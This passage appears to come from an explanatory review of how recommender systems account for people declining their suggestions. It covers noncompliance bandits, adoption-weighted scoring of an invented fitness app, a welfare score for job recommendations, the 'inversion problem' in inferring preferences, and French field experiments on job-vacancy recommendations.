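Treatment 3 is the best treatment to recommend to this population, although compliers would do better with treatment 1. Kallus proved that when no option is best both to recommend and for compliers, every algorithm must have steadily growing regret on at least one of these two criteria. The conflict disappears if there are only two options and recommending one of them never discourages anyone from choosing it, as when an app either shows plan B or shows nothing.

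To learn which treatment is best in itself, Kallus assumes that the average difference between any two treatments is the same whatever people's pattern of compliance. Each recommendation's average result is then a mixture of the treatments' results, in proportions that the system can observe. Suppose 60% of users whom the app recommends plan B follow it and the rest switch to plan C, while 10% of those whom it recommends plan C switch to B. If their average gains are 5.4 and 3.4 points, and *b* and *c* are the gains from the two plans:

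0.6*b* + 0.4*c* = 5.4
0.1*b* + 0.9*c* = 3.4

The solution is *b* = 7 and *c* = 3. Kallus gave two algorithms that solve such equations as they go, and proved that their compliers' regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of users. However, both need a setting that depends on facts the designer does not know in advance, such as the gap between the best treatment and the others. Kallus also built a version that estimates these facts, but it has no guarantee.

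The equations become unreliable when recommendations barely change behaviour. Suppose 32% of users choose plan B when the app recommends it and 30% choose it when the app recommends C. If the true gap between the plans is 4 points, the two averages should differ by only 0.08 points. Overestimating that difference by 0.04 points would raise the estimated gap to 6 points.

*What Do We Care About in Bandits with Noncompliance?* (Della Penna, 2026) proposes an algorithm, BRACE, that guards against this. It recommends options evenly at random and solves the equations only when the data show that the solution is stable. Until then, it reports that each treatment's value could lie anywhere in the possible range. If assumptions much like Kallus's hold within each of a limited number of user groups, then with high probability BRACE settles on a treatment only if it is the best one. In the paper's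 simulations, this caution can make BRACE learn more slowly than less careful algorithms on easy problems. In one difficult case, adding a third recommendation that changed behaviour differently provided enough information to identify the best treatment.

### When compliance changes

These bandit algorithms treat people's willingness to comply as fixed. Ngo and colleagues let it change as evidence accumulates. In their model, a treatment has the same effect on everyone, but people have different beliefs about it, and at first no recommendation sways them. The system lets early users choose for themselves. It then recommends the treatment to later users if the early results are good enough to convince a sceptic, and to a small random share of people regardless of the results, to learn more.

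Users can't tell whether the recommendation they receive reflects good results or chance. If a small enough share of recommendations is random, even a sceptic does better on average by following the one they get. Because some recommendations are random, the system can use them, like the random offer of plan B, to estimate the treatment's effect. Once it has a rough estimate, it alternates between recommending treatment and no treatment until one is clearly better.

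Ngo and colleagues proved that with enough users, everyone eventually complies. Regret, measured against giving everyone the best option from the start, grows roughly with the square root of the number of users. The proof relies on the strong assumption that users understand how the system chooses its recommendations and update their beliefs correctly. The system must also know something about their initial beliefs. The method works only if users cannot see earlier results, and a doctor might find it hard to justify hiding those results from patients.

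What people do after ignoring a recommendation can matter as much as how often they ignore it. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (Ma, Bastianello and colleagues, 2026) studies systems such as driving assistants. A driver who ignores a recommended acceleration may pick a slightly different speed or a dangerous one. The paper's algorithm adds random noise to each record of past drivers' actions to protect privacy, then uses the records to learn each recommendation's average loss.

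If the designer knows that most people comply, the algorithm can discard some recommendations without looking at any records. Suppose each action has a cost between 0 and 10, and at least 80% of drivers follow each recommendation. Whatever the other drivers do, recommending an action with a cost of 6 leads to an average cost of at least 4.8, while recommending one with a cost of 1 leads to an average of at most 2.8. Ma and colleagues tested the method only on simulated drivers following another car.

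### Which effect to raise

Della Penna argues that researchers should choose the quantity they want to raise before they choose an algorithm. If the system will keep making suggestions that people can decline, the right quantity is usually the effect of offering a suggestion. This effect covers everyone who receives the suggestion, and researchers can estimate it without assuming that treatments work equally well for people who comply and people who don't.

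Under this arrangement, human discretion can improve results. In Della Penna's example, each of two treatments suits half the patients, and a clinician, unlike the system, can tell which one suits each patient. All the patients benefit if the system recommends that the clinician decide, whereas only half would benefit if it imposed either treatment on everyone. A system could also learn from the clinician's choices.

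The effect on adopters is more useful when the way of offering the treatment is likely to change. Kallus makes this case for clinical trials, because patients who refuse an unproven drug might all take it once a trial shows it works. In one of Della Penna's simulations, the best recommendation under the current arrangement achieves 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, while assigning the best treatment directly would achieve 0.90. Current patients would reasonably want the best recommendation, but future patients would gain more from research that justified changing the arrangement.

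The fitness app's designer may need both quantities. To decide which plan to show, she should compare the effects of offering each one. If she is considering hiring coaches to help people follow plan A, she needs to know how much the plan helps those who follow it. She should still test the coaching in a small randomized trial first, because people who would follow plan A only with a coach may gain less than the 10% who follow it on their own.

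## Scoring suggestions that may be declined

Once she has estimates of each plan's adoption rate and value if adopted, the fitness app's designer can compare the plans by a single number. Suppose a share *a* of the users who see a plan follow it and gain *v* points on average. The others carry on as they would have done anyway and gain *b* points, the fallback. The average over everyone who sees the plan is

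expected outcome = *a* × *v* + (1 − *a*) × *b* = *b* + *a* × (*v* − *b*)

If a share *a* of users follow the plan and gain *v*, but would have gained *b* without the app, the effect of the offer is *a* × (*v* − *b*), and the effect on adopters is *v* − *b*. If followers and decliners have different fallbacks, the designer should subtract the followers' fallback. In the invented trial of plan B, followers would have scored 53 points without the app, while decliners scored 50, so the designer should subtract 53.

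A fallback of zero suits users who would not exercise without help. But someone who already cycles to work might gain 6.5 points in twelve weeks without help. The table shows what each plan adds at three different fallbacks.

| Plan | Adoption rate | Value if adopted | Gain if *b* = 0 | Gain if *b* = 5.5 | Gain if *b* = 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10 | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| E | 20% | 8 | 1.6 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
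| B | 30% | 7 | 2.1 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| C | 50% | 3 | 1.5 | −1.25 | −1.75 |
| D | 45% | 2 | 0.9 | −1.58 | −2.03 |

The better users do unaided, the more demanding the best suggestion becomes. Each additional point of fallback lowers a plan's gain by its adoption rate, so the popular plans lose their advantage fastest. Plan C is best only for people who would lose more than 3 points unaided, such as patients recovering from an operation. Plan B is best for fallbacks between −3 and 5 (inactive users), plan E between 5 and 6 (fairly active users), and plan A between 6 and 10 (the cyclist). Above 10, the app should make no suggestion.

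Plans C and D harm active users because those who follow either plan give up a better routine of their own. Higher adoption increases the harm. If only 10% of active users followed plan C, active users would lose 0.35 points on average instead of 1.75.

The app can raise average fitness more by showing different plans to different people. If half its users are inactive, with a fallback of 0, and half are active, with a fallback of 6.5, showing everyone plan B adds 1.125 points on average. Showing plan B to the inactive users and plan A to the active ones adds slightly more, 1.225 points. This comparison assumes that active and inactive people are equally likely to follow each plan, which the designer would have to check. Showing everyone plan C, the most popular plan, would lower average fitness by 0.125 points.

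The formula also assumes that seeing a plan has no effect on people who decline it. Nine in ten users decline plan A. If seeing it discouraged each of them enough to lose 0.4 points, the average loss of 0.36 points per user (0.9 × 0.4) would exceed the gain of 0.35 among active users. Multiplying an adoption rate by an estimated value would miss this loss, which a randomized trial of the offer would measure.

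### When adoption does not change the ranking

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe adoption by one number, θ, which in their basic model is the same for every recommendation. If people follow either the whole of a piece of advice or none of it, the expected result is

θ × (result of the advice) + (1 − θ) × (result of the baseline policy)

The second term is the same for every option, and θ scales every option's first term equally. The advice with the highest value is therefore best whether 10% or 90% of people follow it. If 20% of users followed each of the five exercise plans and the fallback was 2 points, the plans would add 1.6, 1.2, 1.0, 0.2 and 0 points, in the same order as their values. This result does not extend to plans that people follow only in part.

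Multiplying every adoption rate by the same factor leaves the ranking unchanged, so the designer only needs to know how the rates compare. She could use first-week completion in place of twelve-week adoption if it overstated every plan's rate by the same factor. In the earlier example, however, it overstated plan A's rate fourfold and plan C's by only 14%.

### When people weigh the suggestion against their own answer

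So far each plan has had a fixed adoption rate, but in many settings people accept a suggestion only if they expect it to beat what they could do themselves. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) studies a classifier that outputs a suggested answer and a confidence level. A person then either accepts the answer or works the case out alone.

In the paper's main example, a correct decision is worth 1, a mistake is worth −1, and working alone always leads to the right answer but takes effort valued at 0.5. The fallback of working alone is therefore worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Accepting an answer that has a probability *c* of being right is worth *c* − (1 − *c*) = 2*c* − 1, which exceeds the fallback only if *c* is above 75%. A sensible person who trusts the stated confidence will solve the case herself unless that confidence is above 75%.

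This makes some improvements in accuracy worthless. If the classifier's accuracy on some group of cases rises from 55% to 70%, nothing changes, because the person would ignore its answers either way. A rise from 80% to 90% adds 0.2 per case. So a classifier that does better on the cases where people rely on it can be more useful than one that is more accurate overall.

Bansal and colleagues tried to exploit this by training classifiers to raise the expected value of the joint decision. They tested two types of model on six datasets, four of them real, and used the acceptance rule to simulate human users. The expected value rose in ten of the twelve cases when calculated from the classifiers' own confidence, but results got worse in nine of the twelve when scored on whether the decisions were actually right.

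One reason appears to be that, for credit risk and reoffending, the training produced classifiers with too little confidence for anyone to accept their suggestions. These classifiers scored exactly 0.5, which is what the person achieves alone, whereas the ordinary classifiers scored between 0.52 and 0.58 on actual decisions. The argument that accuracy is the wrong target still holds, because it rests on arithmetic, but the experiments give little reason to think that this way of training would help in practice.

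### A model of job applications

Job recommendations involve another uncertainty, because a job seeker who adopts a suggestion by applying may still be rejected. Bied and colleagues describe each vacancy by two numbers. *U* is the utility the job would give the seeker, which depends on things like pay, hours and commute. *p* is the probability that she gets the job if she applies. She also has personal reasons for liking or disliking the job, worth ε, which she knows and the recommender does not.

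Applying costs her some effort, *k*, and a rejection costs her *R* in disappointment. If she applies, she can expect

*p* × (value of having the job) + (1 − *p*) × (value of searching on − *R*) − *k*

If she doesn't apply, she keeps the value of searching on. She should therefore apply when *p* times the advantage of having the job exceeds (1 − *p*) × *R* + *k*. Bied and colleagues express all these quantities as flows of utility over time, allowing for the chance that the job ends, and divide by *p*. The seeker then applies if *U* + ε exceeds the *reservation utility*:

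*U*\* = (utility of searching on) − *R* + (*k* + *R*) / *p*

The last term rises steeply as the chance of success falls. If *k* and *R* add up to 0.1, the term equals 1 for a vacancy with a 10% chance of a hire, 5 at 2% and 10 at 1%. A vacancy with a low chance of a hire is therefore worth the effort of applying only if the job is very good.

The *surplus*, Δ = *U* − *U*\*, is the amount by which the job exceeds this threshold before personal tastes come in. The seeker applies if Δ + ε is positive. Bied and colleagues assume that ε follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped with somewhat heavier tails than the normal distribution, and has a spread σ. The probability of applying is then

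*p*ₐ = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

At a surplus of zero, half of all seekers apply.

### From applications to welfare

A vacancy that the seeker skips brings her nothing. If she applies, her expected gain is *p* × (Δ + ε), the margin by which the job clears her threshold times the chance that she gets it. The costs of applying and of rejection are already part of the threshold. Averaging over all possible tastes gives the vacancy's welfare score:

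Γ = *p* × σ × log(1 + e^(Δ/σ))

If a vacancy becomes slightly more attractive, only the people who apply benefit, so the average margin rises at the rate *p*ₐ. Adding up these increases, from a vacancy so poor that nobody applies to one with a surplus of Δ, gives the logarithmic expression σ × log(1 + e^(Δ/σ)).

The probability of not applying, 1 − *p*ₐ, equals 1 / (1 + e^(Δ/σ)). Substituting it into the formula and leaving out the constant σ, which does not affect the ranking, gives

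Γ = *p* × [−log(1 − *p*ₐ)]

A designer can calculate this without measuring utility. She needs only two predictions, the chance that the seeker applies and the chance that an applicant gets the job, and an employment service can learn both from its records. She could instead estimate utility directly from wages, commuting times and so on, but then she would have to decide how each contributes to it.

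Γ is a product of three factors:

Γ = *p* × *p*ₐ × *m*, where *m* = −log(1 − *p*ₐ) / *p*ₐ

This has the same form as the score for the exercise plans. The adoption rate is *p*ₐ, and the gain per adopter is *p* × *m*. The fitness app's designer measures the gain per adopter in a trial, while here the model infers it from how many people apply.

The factor *m* is the average margin among seekers who apply, in units of σ. It is almost exactly 1 when very few people apply, 1.12 when 20% do, 1.39 at 50% and 2.56 at 90%. When nine in ten seekers apply for a job, most of them probably want it badly, whereas when only one in two hundred does, those few mostly have some personal reason that is just enough to make them apply.

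A single application does not show the size of the gain, because a seeker will apply both for a job that is slightly better than continuing to search and for one she has wanted for years. The chance of success affects her decision only by moving the threshold a vacancy must clear. Two vacancies that clear their thresholds by the same margin attract the same number of applications. If one offers a 6% chance of a hire and the other a 2% chance, showing her the first is worth three times as much.

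Bied and colleagues prove that ranking by Γ gives the best list of any length. If a list includes a vacancy with a lower Γ than one it leaves out, swapping the two raises the seeker's expected gain. Ranking by another score still improves on searching without help if vacancies with higher scores have a higher Γ on average and the recommender does not slow down the search.

### Three vacancies

Rankings by applications, by hires and by Γ can each put a different vacancy first, as in this invented example.

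| Vacancy | Chance of a hire if she applies (*p*) | Chance that she applies (*p*ₐ) | Expected hires (*p* × *p*ₐ) | Γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2% | 50% | 0.010 | 0.0139 |
| Y | 6% | 20% | 0.012 | 0.0134 |
| Z | 1% | 60% | 0.006 | 0.0092 |

A recommender that ranks vacancies by predicted applications would put Z first, although an applicant has only a 1% chance of getting the job. One that ranks them by predicted hires would put Y first. Ranking by Γ would put X first. Y would lead to 20% more hires than X, but a hire at X is worth 24% more to the person hired (1.386 / 1.116), because X's applicants want the job more than Y's applicants want theirs.

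X's lead over Y is only 3.5%, so a small error in any of the predictions could reverse it. The lead also depends on the distribution assumed for tastes, and would be 19% with normally distributed tastes and the same probabilities. With X and Y this close on Γ, a designer has no strong reason to prefer either, but she can be fairly confident that Z is the worst of the three.

Now suppose people are a hundred times less likely to apply, so the chances are 0.5% for X, 0.2% for Y and 0.6% for Z. The factor *m* is between 1.001 and 1.003 for all three, and Γ is almost the same as expected hires: 0.00010 for X, 0.00012 for Y and 0.00006 for Z. Y ranks first on both measures. When applications are this rare, the people who apply clear the threshold by about the same average margin for every vacancy, so the vacancies differ only in the number of hires.

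The second case is closer to what happened in France, where application rates were similarly low, so a designer there could rank by expected hires and lose very little. Ranking by applications alone is riskier because it ignores the chance that an application succeeds, and so puts Z first in both cases.

### Assumptions about the job seeker

The model assumes that seekers know their chance of getting each job. Suppose a seeker believes she has a 20% chance of getting vacancy Z when the true figure is 1%. She may apply even though it isn't worth the effort, and Γ will count her application as evidence of a large gain. Being wrong about which other jobs are available does less harm. In the basic model, it doesn't change the best ranking, and the recommendations also correct the mistake.

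Bied and colleagues also assume that seekers do not look ahead. A seeker who expects good recommendations next week can be choosier today. This reduces the benefit of the recommender, because taking a job now means giving up a more promising search. An approximate correction in the paper multiplies the benefit by d / (d + h), where d is the rate at which seekers discount the future plus the rate at which jobs end, and h is the rate at which recommended vacancies lead to hires. If d is 2% a month and h is 6%, the true benefit is about a quarter (0.02 / 0.08) of the one calculated for seekers who do not look ahead.

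In the model, looking ahead never turns a benefit into a loss. But it makes the ideal ranking hard to find, because the ranking affects how choosy people are, which in turn affects which ranking is best.

The model also leaves out competition between job seekers. If an employment service recommends vacancy Y to 500 people and 100 of them apply, a 6% chance each implies six hires, even if the employer has only one post to fill. A recommender used at scale would have to limit how often it shows each vacancy. Bied and colleagues mention methods that do this by adjusting the scores for all seekers together. Their score also counts only job seekers' welfare, not employers'.

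Finally, seekers in the model apply only when applying is in their interest. The exercise plans help show what this assumption implies. Suppose that every user who keeps to a plan is certain to get what she expected from it, so that *p* is 1, and that users choose as sensibly as the job seekers in the model. Γ then depends only on the adoption rate, and plan C ranks first at 0.69, followed by D (0.60), B (0.36), E (0.22) and A (0.11).

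Plan D adds the least fitness for inactive users but comes second here. By measuring only fitness, the designer ignores the effort, boredom and sore knees that a plan involves. Using Γ instead would mean treating refusals as users' judgement that plan A is rarely worth the trouble. Γ is the better guide to their welfare if they decline the plan for good reasons, but it will mislead her if they decline because they are tired when the app shows it and later regret their choice.

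### The inversion problem

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2023) call a task an inversion problem when its goal depends on a mental state, such as a preference or an expert's considered judgement, that behavioural data do not directly measure. They compare such data with sonar readings. A submarine's instruments record how long a sound takes to return, and physicists can convert that time into the distance the commander wants because they know how temperature, pressure and salt affect the speed of sound in water. A designer who wants to infer preferences from clicks or purchases likewise needs a theory of how preferences lead to behaviour.

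Bied and colleagues' formula is a small example of such a theory. It converts application rates into gains under the assumptions that people apply whenever they expect to benefit and that their tastes follow a particular distribution. Kleinberg and Mullainathan are more concerned with cases where people act against their own wishes. They imagine a "smart pantry" that learns what its owner eats and orders food accordingly. The owner can't resist tortilla chips and used to limit himself to a few small bags. As the pantry learns how much he eats, it orders larger bags and he eats more, which leaves him worse off even though the pantry's predictions are accurate.

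More data of the same kind would improve the pantry's predictions without showing which purchases the owner regrets. Collecting more data from experts has a similar limit. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite research suggesting that radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift. An algorithm that learns to predict radiologists' diagnoses will learn the effects of fatigue along with their skill, however many X-rays its developers collect.

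They also describe evidence from an audit of Facebook by Agan and colleagues. In the United States, Facebook's algorithm ranked posts by friends of another race lower, even after the researchers allowed for how interesting users found the content. When asked, users valued posts from both groups of friends about equally. The researchers did not find the same pattern in Facebook's friend suggestions, which people respond to more deliberately. In a laboratory experiment, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. These results suggest that the algorithm had learned from hasty clicks that did not reflect what users wanted.

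In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show how this can happen even if a platform only wants to make its users happy. They model each user as having an impulsive side and a thoughtful side, and measure welfare by the thoughtful side's preferences. After each item, such as a video, the impulsive side may move straight on to the next one. If it doesn't, the thoughtful side decides whether to stay.

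Suppose a woman wants to watch five videos on average. Each is worth 1.5 units to her, and watching any video takes time she could spend on something else worth 1 unit. If she stops when she has had enough, she gains 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 units. Further videos are worth nothing to her but still take up her time. The table shows what happens as the videos become harder to resist.

| Chance that a video draws her into the next one | Average videos watched | Net benefit to her |
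|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 2/3 | 7 | 0.5 |
| 3/4 | 8 | −0.5 |

Up to the third row, a company tracking viewing would think its platform was improving. In the fourth row, a visit does her more harm than good on average. Her thoughtful side can foresee this, so she stops opening the app, and her viewing falls from seven videos to none. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such sudden departures to quitting an addictive product "cold turkey".

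Better videos can increase viewing too. If she wanted to watch seven videos instead of five and could stop when she liked, she would gain 3.5 units. She also watches seven videos on average in the third row, where she gains only 0.5, so the platform cannot tell the two cases apart from viewing time. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that a platform needs to find out which kinds of content increase viewing but make users worse off. They do not conclude that platforms should avoid everything that appeals to impulse, since some of it also serves people well.

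Kleinberg and Mullainathan suggest two partial remedies. One is to compare behaviours that take different amounts of thought. If people often click on a type of article but rarely read it to the end, the clicks are probably poor evidence of what they want. Giving more weight to the behaviours that take more thought would reduce the error but not remove it, because even those are partly automatic.

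The other remedy is to ask a small sample of users what they want on reflection and apply the answers to similar people. A survey might show that 50-year-old pantry owners regret eating so many chips while teenage athletes do not. After twelve weeks, the fitness app could ask some users whether they are glad they kept to their plan, and some who declined whether they wish they had started. Even rough answers would help the designer decide whether low adoption of plan A reflects a sensible judgement or a passing mood.

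It is unclear how much the inversion problem matters for job recommendations. Kleinberg and Mullainathan think that such problems may be much more common than tasks where predicting behaviour is enough. Bied and colleagues, who tested their model in two field experiments, found only a modest loss from ranking by predicted applications instead of Γ. But because their Γ rests on the assumption that job seekers apply only when they stand to gain, the comparison could not detect applications sent out of habit or false hope.

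Balancing objectives is a separate problem from measuring them. A route planner can weigh driving time against fuel because it has figures for both, and the fitness app can weigh adoption against measured fitness in the same way. But if nobody has asked users whether they regret following a plan, no choice of weights can account for their regret.

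## Job recommendations in France: two field experiments

Bied and colleagues tested their model with France Travail, the French public employment service, in the region around Lyon. In the first experiment, they compared two existing ways of ranking vacancies with mixtures of the two. They used the results to build better algorithms for the second experiment.

### The two starting algorithms

The *criteria algorithm* imitates the one France Travail already used. It compares each vacancy with the job seeker's profile and stated wishes on ten criteria, scores each criterion from 0 to 1, and takes a weighted average. Occupation and skills each carry about a third of the weight, distance a tenth, and the wage about 7%. Diplomas, languages, working hours and a few other criteria share the rest. In an early version, described in *Designing labor market recommender systems* (Alfonso Naya, Bied and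 colleagues, 2021), a vacancy got the full wage score if it paid more than the job seeker's stated minimum, so a job at double the minimum scored no higher on pay than one that barely exceeded it.

The *hiring algorithm*, which the researchers call Vadore.0, learned from past hires. For each hire in the records, the developers took the vacancy that person filled and a random sample of other vacancies, then adjusted the algorithm so that the filled vacancy outscored the others by a set margin as often as possible. One neural network turns data about a job seeker into a list of 872 numbers, a second does the same for a vacancy, and the score depends on how well the two lists go together. The algorithm can use information that the ten criteria leave out, such as the text of the advert, the size of the firm and the number of people who have already applied.

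The developers tested both algorithms on five weeks of data held out from training. About 130,000 vacancies were open in a typical week. The hiring algorithm ranked the job a person got among its top 100 recommendations in roughly 57% of cases, compared with about 5% for the criteria algorithm. Using the best possible weights for the same criteria raised that share, but it stayed below 20%. The test measures how well an algorithm predicts where people end up, which may not be where they would most like to work.

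The two rankings put very different vacancies at the top. Bied's team compared them for 60,299 job seekers in transport and logistics, who had 18,873 vacancies to choose from. The vacancy with the best hiring score ranked 2,027th on average by the criteria score, and the vacancy with the best criteria score ranked 4,403rd by the hiring score. Some extreme cases inflate these averages, but even the medians, 381 and 3,093, are far outside a top-ten list. The typical top vacancy on the hiring score offered an estimated 6% chance of a hire and a fit of 0.46 with the seeker's criteria, compared with 2% and 0.98 for the typical top vacancy on the criteria score.

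Alfonso Naya and colleagues expressed the same gap in applications. At the median, a job seeker would need 12 applications to vacancies like those the hiring algorithm recommends for an even chance of a job, and 54 to vacancies like those the criteria algorithm recommends. But the hiring algorithm's recommendations were a poorer fit, most often because the job paid less than the seeker wanted or offered the wrong type of contract. The fit worsened most for women, experienced workers and people who could not travel far. Ranking vacancies by the product of the two scores reduced the chance of a hire only slightly and made the loss of fit much smaller. The researchers calculated these results from past data, before any job seeker had seen the lists.

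### The first experiment

In March 2022 the researchers emailed invitations to 102,314 randomly selected job seekers, and 18,947 of them took part in the survey. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five algorithms, which selected ten job adverts for them. Participants had to rate the first two adverts out of ten before they could continue. The next page showed these two and three more, with links to apply, and a further page, which people could skip, showed the remaining five. The click and application rates count all ten adverts, so they probably include many that nobody looked at.

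Three of the five algorithms were mixtures. The researchers first built a pool of adverts that ranked in the top 25 on either score, plus any that did fairly well on both. They sorted the pool by hiring score, kept the top 25%, 50% or 75%, and ranked these by criteria score. With a pool of 52 adverts, for example, the half mixture keeps the 26 with the best hiring scores and shows the ten that best fit the seeker's criteria. The smaller the share kept, the closer the list comes to the hiring algorithm's own. Because the method uses only ranks, nobody has to decide how much fit to trade for a percentage point of hiring chance.

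The table shows how each algorithm differed from the criteria algorithm. The chance of a hire, clicks and applications are in percentage points.

| Algorithm | Fit with criteria | Estimated chance of a hire | Rating (0–10) | Clicks | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture, top 75% kept | −0.05 | +1.5 | +0.10 | +0.18 | +0.038 |
| Mixture, top 50% kept | −0.16 | +3.6 | +0.24 | +0.64 | +0.065 |
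| Mixture, top 25% kept | −0.18 | +3.9 | +0.21 | +0.43 | +0.053 |
| Hiring algorithm | −0.19 | +4.6 | +0.15 | +0.46 | +0.073 |

Job seekers clicked on 4.2% of the criteria algorithm's adverts, and the half mixture got about 15% more clicks. The hiring algorithm and the quarter mixture also got significantly more clicks than the criteria algorithm, but the three-quarter mixture did not. All four got better ratings than the criteria algorithm, although the three-quarter mixture's advantage was significant only at the 10% level.

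The results for applications are much weaker. The hiring algorithm raised the application rate by about 16% from a baseline of 0.45%, which was significant only at the 10% level. None of the mixtures made a significant difference. With about 3,800 people in each group, the hiring algorithm's advantage was about 28 applications. The whole experiment led to three recorded hires, too few for any comparison.

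Bied and colleagues conclude that the half mixture outperformed both algorithms it combines. They have good evidence that it beat the criteria algorithm. Its lead over the hiring algorithm was 0.09 points in ratings and 0.18 percentage points in clicks. The standard errors of the click estimates are about 0.21, so the lead in clicks could easily be chance. The result was a reasonable basis for designing the next experiment but not much more.

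### Six algorithms in the second experiment

The researchers then built an *application algorithm*, which predicts whether a person will apply for a vacancy. They also built a *combined algorithm*, Vadore.2, as a practical approximation to ranking by Γ, the welfare score from their model. It still predicts hires but also takes the ten criteria and the predicted application as inputs. In June 2023 they tested both against the original two algorithms and two others. One was a half-and-half mixture of the combined algorithm and the criteria algorithm. The other, the *boosted algorithm*, had the same target as the original hiring algorithm but used gradient boosting, a very common method, instead of neural networks.

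This time they invited 150,000 people and 30,973 took part.

| Algorithm | Average rating (0–10) | Applications per 1,000 recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Hiring | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| Boosted | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Half mixture | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| Combined | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| Application | 5.7 | 6.9 |

The two best algorithms roughly doubled the application rate. Every algorithm except the original hiring algorithm got significantly more applications than the criteria algorithm. The paper's tables give two different rates for the criteria algorithm, 1.5 and 3.1 per 1,000. Only 3.1 fits the total of 1,752 applications, if the experimental groups were about the same size.

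The boosted algorithm got a third more applications than the original hiring algorithm, although both predict the same target. Some of the differences between algorithms may therefore come from how well they use the data rather than from what they predict. The researchers also varied the display for the application algorithm, the combined algorithm and the mixture. Some participants saw only the adverts, while others also saw personal scores or an explanation of the recommendation. Application rates hardly differed between these versions.

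Hires remained extremely rare. The paper reports that the mixture's hiring rate was about three times the criteria algorithm's and calls the difference significant at the 10% level, though its table does not mark it as significant. With groups of equal size, the published rates work out to one hire among the people who saw the criteria algorithm's adverts and 13 among the four times as many people who saw the mixture's. One more hire in the first group would have halved the ratio.

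### What makes people apply

According to the model, a seeker applies if the job is attractive enough to justify the effort, given her chance of getting it. Bied and colleagues tested this on 499,200 recommendations from the two experiments, using the criteria score as a proxy for the job's utility. Both scores contain errors, which tend to make their effects look too small. The researchers therefore relied on the differences in scores that resulted from randomly assigning people to algorithms.

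The estimates show that both utility and the chance of a hire affect applications. In the simplest estimate, the application rate is 0.17 percentage points higher for a vacancy that fits the criteria better by 0.2. Raising the chance of a hire from 2% to 6% adds 0.47 points, while raising it from 6% to 10% adds only 0.09. The second increase adds less because the threshold for applying depends on 1 divided by the chance of a hire, which falls from 50 to about 17 in the first step but only from about 17 to 10 in the second. Without the random assignment, the estimated effect of the hiring chance would have been about 40% smaller.

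This method assumes that the choice of algorithm affects applications only through the two scores, which the second experiment gives some reason to doubt. The application algorithm's adverts had a lower average hiring score than the hiring algorithm's but fitted the criteria slightly better, by 0.05. The better fit should have added about 0.04 percentage points to the application rate, but the actual gap was 0.29 points. The application algorithm's recommendations presumably reflected something that job seekers care about but neither score measures. This makes the exact size of each effect uncertain, though it doesn't overturn the finding that both utility and the chance of a hire matter.

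### Comparing the algorithms by expected gain

The researchers calculated Γ for each recommendation by estimating the two probabilities in its formula from the second experiment's data. They fitted the predictions on half of the participants and compared the algorithms on the other half, and repeated this for 500 random splits.

| Algorithm | Chance of applying | Chance of a hire if she applies | Γ (× 10,000) |
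|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | 0.25% | 0.43% | 0.32 |
| Boosted | 0.49% | 1.14% | 0.83 |
| Hiring | 0.44% | 1.38% | 0.85 |
| Half mixture | 0.55% | 1.54% | 0.99 |
| Application | 0.68% | 1.36% | 1.12 |
| Combined | 0.60% | 1.87% | 1.22 |
| Ideal list | 0.66% | 1.94% | 1.35 |

The combined algorithm has the highest Γ of the algorithms that people actually used, 3.8 times the criteria algorithm's and 9% higher than the application algorithm's. It gets fewer applications than the application algorithm, but they succeed more often. Adding the criteria score to it in the half mixture reduced both applications and their success rate, perhaps because the combined algorithm already used the criteria as inputs.

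Each person's ideal list consists of the ten available vacancies with the highest estimated Γ. The combined algorithm reaches about 90% of the ideal list's value, and the application algorithm reaches 83%. The ideal list scores highest by construction, because the same estimates are used to select and evaluate it. If Γ is overestimated for some vacancies, the ideal list will tend to include them, and the real gap between it and the algorithms will be smaller than these figures suggest.

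These comparisons depend on very few hires. The published rates imply about 32 among the 1,752 applications, and each split used only about half of them to learn which applications succeed. The estimates predict about ten hires for the combined algorithm and eight for the mixture, but the actual numbers were about four and 13. Counts this small can differ a good deal by chance, but the actual hires do not support the claim that the combined algorithm beats the mixture. The evidence for that claim comes from the model and from applications, which people did send in larger numbers.

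The hiring rates are also very low in absolute terms. By these estimates, a list of ten adverts from the combined algorithm leads to a hire for about one person in 820, compared with one in 3,100 for the criteria algorithm. An employment service can send such lists cheaply and often, so even small gains might be worth having.

### Do recommendations help people find work?

Neither experiment included a group without recommendations. The results show which lists attract more applications, but an application for a recommended job may replace one that the person would have sent elsewhere. The participants had also chosen to open an email about jobs, so they may have been more interested in recommendations than most job seekers. Γ measures welfare only if the model is right, and the researchers did not follow up to find out whether people were better off.

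*The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search* (Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with La Bonne Boîte ("the right firm"), a French website that uses administrative records to predict which firms will hire soon, whether or not they have advertised a post. In late 2019, the researchers emailed 533,557 job seekers the names of a few such firms and suggested that they apply. A comparison group of 266,740 job seekers got no email.

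Over the next four months, about 19% of the people who received no email found a job, and the emails made no significant difference to this share. But they appeared to raise the share who found a short-term contract by 0.14 percentage points from 15.4%, or about 1% (*p* = 0.09). If the effect is real, about 750 more people found short-term work. The increase came mainly from the kinds of firms that the emails recommended.

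The effect of the offer was small mostly because few people changed their behaviour. In a survey, job seekers said they had contacted 7.3% of the firms recommended to them, but Behaghel and colleagues estimate that they would have contacted 6.2% anyway, so the emails added only about one percentage point. This estimate assumes that applications prompted by an email succeed as often as others, and only 26% of the people invited to the survey replied.

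The recommendations were fairly good. One in 143 applications to the recommended firms led to a job, compared with an estimated one in 386 for applications spread across all the firms on the website. Applications to firms with above-average predicted hiring succeeded 3.4 times as often as applications to the rest. Without a recommendation, people would have applied to 6.7% of the more promising firms and 5.3% of the less promising ones, so they seem to have had little idea which firms were more likely to hire them. Applications to firms in a neighbouring occupation succeeded about a third less often than applications in the seeker's own, although this difference was not statistically significant.

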